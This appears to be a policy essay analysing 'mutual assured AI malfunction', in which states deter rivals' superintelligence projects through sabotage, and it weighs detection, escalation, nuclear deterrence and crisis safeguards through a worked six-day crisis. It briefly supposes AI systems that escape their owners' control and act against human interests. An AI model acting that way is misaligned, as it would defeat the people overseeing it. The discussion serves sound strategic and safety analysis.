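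The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks a rival's AI project before the project has harmed anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

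### A threat without a treaty

When A enforces a treaty, it accuses B of breaking a promise. Under MAIM, B has promised nothing, and A attacks when it judges B's project too dangerous to tolerate. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, considers this difference critical in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. States that enforce agreed standards can point to the violated standard, whereas pre-emptive strikes become more likely partly because no such standards exist. Without a treaty that sets out what to avoid, a state has to guess what its rival will tolerate.

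When verification is weak, a state gains less safety from keeping its promise. If a rival may attack on "credible evidence" of a violation, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, a state that complies can still be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that a treaty could work without force. They call a moratorium without verification toothless and expect states to break it unless someone threatens them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could help bring about agreements, since wary rivals would sign only if they could detect and stop violations.

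So MAIM could replace a treaty or enforce one. Both uses depend on four premises: A can detect a dangerous project in time, A can disable it, B believes that A would do so, and the conflict stays limited.

### Seeing the project in time

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is probably true of the largest, but a state might hide tens of thousands of chips. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that even a complete count of chips and buildings would be enough, because new algorithms and more efficient use of data also matter and are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less computing than they expected. Arnold worries that A could mistake a national cloud-computing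 programme for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid because the breakthrough was in the model's design. Progress might also come in bursts too short to investigate.

Hendrycks and Khoja give A a more definite sign to look for, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design the next generation. They say most projections leave months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to intervene. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

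This addresses Arnold's worry about speed better than his worry about recognising a dangerous project. David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually. If AI did 20 per cent of B's research in January and 5 percentage points more each month, it would be doing all of it 16 months later, and no single month's increase would look like crossing a line. Training a model to write software would also make it better at AI research, and B might not know how much better until afterwards. Vague red lines may keep B cautious, but they also leave A's officials arguing about whether B has crossed one.

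Hendrycks and colleagues hope that A could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because A would be threatening to attack if B crossed a line, but would need the inspections to know whether B had crossed it. A could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be far more aggressive than threatening the project itself.

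### Disabling it

B would have trouble protecting a very large project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

However, even a successful attack may only delay a project, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed AI development in both countries. He had not yet seen even missile strikes stop it completely, though he admits that a few games are weak evidence.

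A threat of sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that if B obeys the threat it loses its project, which is about all it would lose if it ignored the threat and A attacked, so B may as well try. If the project costs 10 and success is worth 100, B should continue as long as it has more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Sabotage would have to work more than nine times in ten to deter it. If sabotage worked half the time, B would still expect to gain 40, and A would have to threaten more than 40 in additional harm to deter it. A would then be relying on punishment as well as sabotage, which Abecassis thinks is much more likely to escalate.

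Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. They argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push B towards safer ones, and that B would have to divert money from research to protection. If B fortified its sites and refused to talk, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. The first two points are reasonable, but the third is weaker because a state that feared an unjustified attack would fortify its sites too.

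### Making the threat believable and the conflict small

B may doubt that A would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American project might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing data centres as outrageous.

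Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, without needing to be convinced about superintelligence. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that A could show its resolve by starting with small attacks.

As with other penalties, B would find threats of the mildest attacks the most believable, but those attacks might delay it by only a few weeks.

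Rehman and colleagues warn that A could attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had thought of MAIM. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria support this view, since Israel bombed reactors there without any theory of mutual sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If governments came to agree, they might carry out some attacks that present norms discourage.

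In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as its proponents describe, and imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and not all of the cases in which the United States refuses to back down would lead to war, because it might simply move its projects underground.

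### How a limited attack could grow

*B could mistake a small attack for the start of a large one.* Even if A fired missiles to destroy only one building, B could not be sure of their targets or warheads until they landed. China built its longest-range missiles, including the DF-41 and DF-5B that Delaney mentions, to carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one in flight would have particular reason to fear a nuclear attack. Cyberattacks can also mislead. Software that A plants in a power company's network to switch off one data centre might also let A black out a city, and B's engineers might find it before they knew which A intended.

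*The attack could damage military systems by accident.* Companies increasingly supply the same AI to businesses and armed forces. In 2024 Anthropic put its Claude model on a top-secret system to help the American nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks, according to a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A strike on a data centre or its power supply could therefore interrupt military systems that A never meant to touch, including, at worst, part of the network that a government uses to command its nuclear forces. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains in the same collection that disabling such a network would disarm a state only temporarily, so an attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical strikes. Knowing this, B's commanders might expect a missile attack if their network failed after a clumsy strike on an AI company.

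*B could retaliate against A's AI sites.* This looks proportionate, and the conflict might end there. But Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, notes that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own AI sites to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. If A is far behind, it loses little when B destroys its data centres in return. B would therefore have to threaten something A values more, such as its navy or its power grid, which would widen the conflict beyond AI.

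*B could hurry to finish before A stopped it.* Suppose B needs 60 more days and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a crippling attack on any given day. Its project then has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If B skipped its safety tests and finished in 30 days, the chance would rise to 55 per cent. But A might notice the rush and think its fears were confirmed. If that doubled the daily risk to 4 per cent, B would be back at about 30 per cent, with an untested model and half as much time to negotiate. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a further step, in which each side expects the other to attack once its own project seems close to success, and so has a reason to attack first.

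*B could blame the wrong state.* Other countries may want to stop a leading AI project too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Suppose A and a third state, C, each carry out half of the sabotage attacks on B, and B's investigators always recognise A's work but mistake C's for A's 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 attacks, B would blame A for 65, including 15 by C. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter B whoever is behind it. That may be right about deterrence, but B would have to choose a target if it decided to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, when writing about terrorists, that hard-to-trace attacks raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

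### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

Fearon thinks superintelligence is very unlikely to let its owner defeat a nuclear power, although much of the fear behind MAIM comes from the idea that it would. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys or hide more weapons. Better AI would not remove these problems. Even if a state had a perfect missile shield, its enemy could smuggle bombs into its cities.

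Economic growth also does not cancel the protection that nuclear weapons give a country's rivals. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, but its weapons protect it well against invasion. Fearon concludes that a rival's lead in AI does not justify panic, extreme arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

If he is right, the first state to build superintelligence would gain less than MAIM assumes, and A would have less reason to stop B. But A would still have a motive to attack if it feared that B would lose control of its AI, because threatening B's cities cannot deter an AI that nobody controls. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own against human interests.

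A's leaders might also disagree with Fearon and, as Mueller stresses, they would act on what they believed. Suppose each of two nuclear powers would lose 100 if the other struck first, 60 if it struck first itself and suffered retaliation, and nothing if neither struck. Each should strike only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to strike. Suppose one power's leaders then come to believe, wrongly, that AI can locate most of the enemy's hidden missiles, so that they would lose only 20 by striking first. They would then strike if they thought an attack was more than 20 per cent likely. If the enemy learned of this belief, it would have good reason to expect an attack and might consider striking first too.

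Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely and sees more danger in such mutual fears during an intense crisis. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which a state can beat a stronger opponent by accepting more risk of nuclear war. MAIM's ladder fits this description well, because each step up is meant to show that A cares more than B does, and B can respond by going higher.

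### One crisis from start to finish

In this version of the earlier example, the undeclared building in B is a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It runs an existing AI model for paying customers, which the agreement permits. B's air force also rents one hall for its air-defence network. The owner should have declared the building, but there is no secret project.

| Day | What happens | What the other side may conclude | Where restraint could enter |
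|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An informant tells A that AI systems in the building are doing AI research on their own | | A waits for a second, independent source |
| 2 | A asks to inspect, and B refuses because of the air force's hall | B is hiding the project | B offers to let neutral inspectors into the other halls |
| 4 | A's hackers shut down the cooling, and every hall overheats | A is blinding B's air defences before an attack | A finds out who else uses the building before it acts |
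| 4, an hour later | B moves its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them | B is preparing to launch | A contacts B, admits the sabotage and says nothing more is coming |
| 5 | B fires conventional missiles at a data centre in A | the warheads may be nuclear | B waits, or limits its reply to a cyberattack |
| 6 | A bombs B's missile bases to prevent another attack | B must use its nuclear missiles or lose them | both leaders agree to a pause |

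Each side in this story makes a bad but understandable decision with the information it has, though no one is reckless or wants a nuclear war.

The table shows six points at which the crisis could stop. If each had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, the crisis would reach the end less than 2 per cent of the time. If each had only a 20 per cent chance, it would reach the end about 26 per cent of the time. These figures may be too low, because the chances are not independent. A government that trusts the informant on day 1 will probably be less inclined to believe B on day 2, and tired officials who fear an attack will find it harder to wait on day 5.

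Restraint is least risky near the beginning. Even if the informant had been right, B would probably not have become dangerous between day 1 and day 4. By the fifth day, a government that waits risks losing weapons or cities. A might still be unwilling to wait if it believed that B was days from building superintelligence, which is one reason claims about sudden breakthroughs are so dangerous in a crisis.

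### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

B can try to make an attack less likely before any crisis begins. Mueller's three approaches are to protect the sites, threaten retaliation and reassure the rival, but each has a weakness in this case.

Protection costs money even if no one attacks, and B has to defend many places while A can choose the weakest. Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks, because A fears B's nuclear weapons. They work much less well against sabotage that is too small or too deniable to justify a nuclear response. If B announces exactly what it will punish, A can safely do anything slightly milder. B could also reassure A by sharing technology, opening its projects to outsiders or even leaving its AI sites exposed to attack, so that A knows it could stop the projects later. Leaving the sites exposed only reassures A if it believes they will stay vulnerable.

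The approaches also conflict with each other. B cannot make its sites as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure A, and sharing technology may help A attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that interfere little with the other approaches, such as getting better at identifying attackers, removing obvious weak points and talking to the rival. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces, though he concedes that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to do so.

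Newer proposals from RAND researchers favor resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring attacks by making the AI industry better able to withstand them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war.

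MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify AI sites in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation, and Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even prefer companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. An industry that can survive an attack is a less tempting target, and its government can wait before hitting back, but the same resilience would also protect a forbidden project. An AI agreement could partly resolve this conflict by letting states protect the data centres that serve customers while keeping large training clusters few, declared and open to inspectors. Chips that serve customers can often train models too, so inspectors would have to check that the protected chips were not training anything forbidden.

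### Safeguards for a crisis

*Agreed ladders of response.* Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know in advance which attacks count as mild and which as severe, so that B doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. This would help most with open attacks. It would help little with covert sabotage, which they recommend partly because it can pass for an ordinary fault. B can't heed a warning that it hasn't noticed or can't trace. Publishing the ladder could also make the milder attacks seem acceptable, so that states used them more often.

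Nuclear powers put many of their missile silos in remote areas, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose doing the same with large data centres so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that data centres should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure, which would have prevented the disaster on day 4. But Mueller observes that placing a possible target near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable. A remote data centre is safer to attack, so A may be more willing to attack it. If moving the sites cut the chance that an attack led to war from 10 per cent to 5, but raised the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 30, the overall risk of war would rise from 1 per cent to 1.5. Separating AI from military systems doesn't have this drawback, but governments would lose some of the money they save by using commercial data centres.

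*Communication channels.* A direct line would have been most useful in the hour after the cooling failed. A could have told B that it had no further attacks planned, and B could have explained why its missiles were moving. B would have had reason to doubt this, since a government about to attack would say the same thing, but A could have supported its message with something B could check, such as bringing its aircraft home. The line would also help if B suspected the wrong state, because A could share technical evidence that pointed to C. A line works only if someone has decided who answers it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 was not running two months later.

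*Rapid inspection* could have ended the crisis on day 2, before either side had done anything it needed to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect sites without revealing their secrets, much as *Agentic Witnessing* proposes for audits, but they call the idea speculative. Human inspectors could do a simpler version now if they were quick enough. The five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows would have been too long, because A's hackers attacked on day 4. A small neutral team based permanently in B might reach most buildings within a day.

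B would still have to admit the inspectors while it feared an attack, and their visit might show A where to aim. A could promise not to attack while the inspectors were inside, and B would probably find the promise easier to believe if a few of them were A's own citizens.
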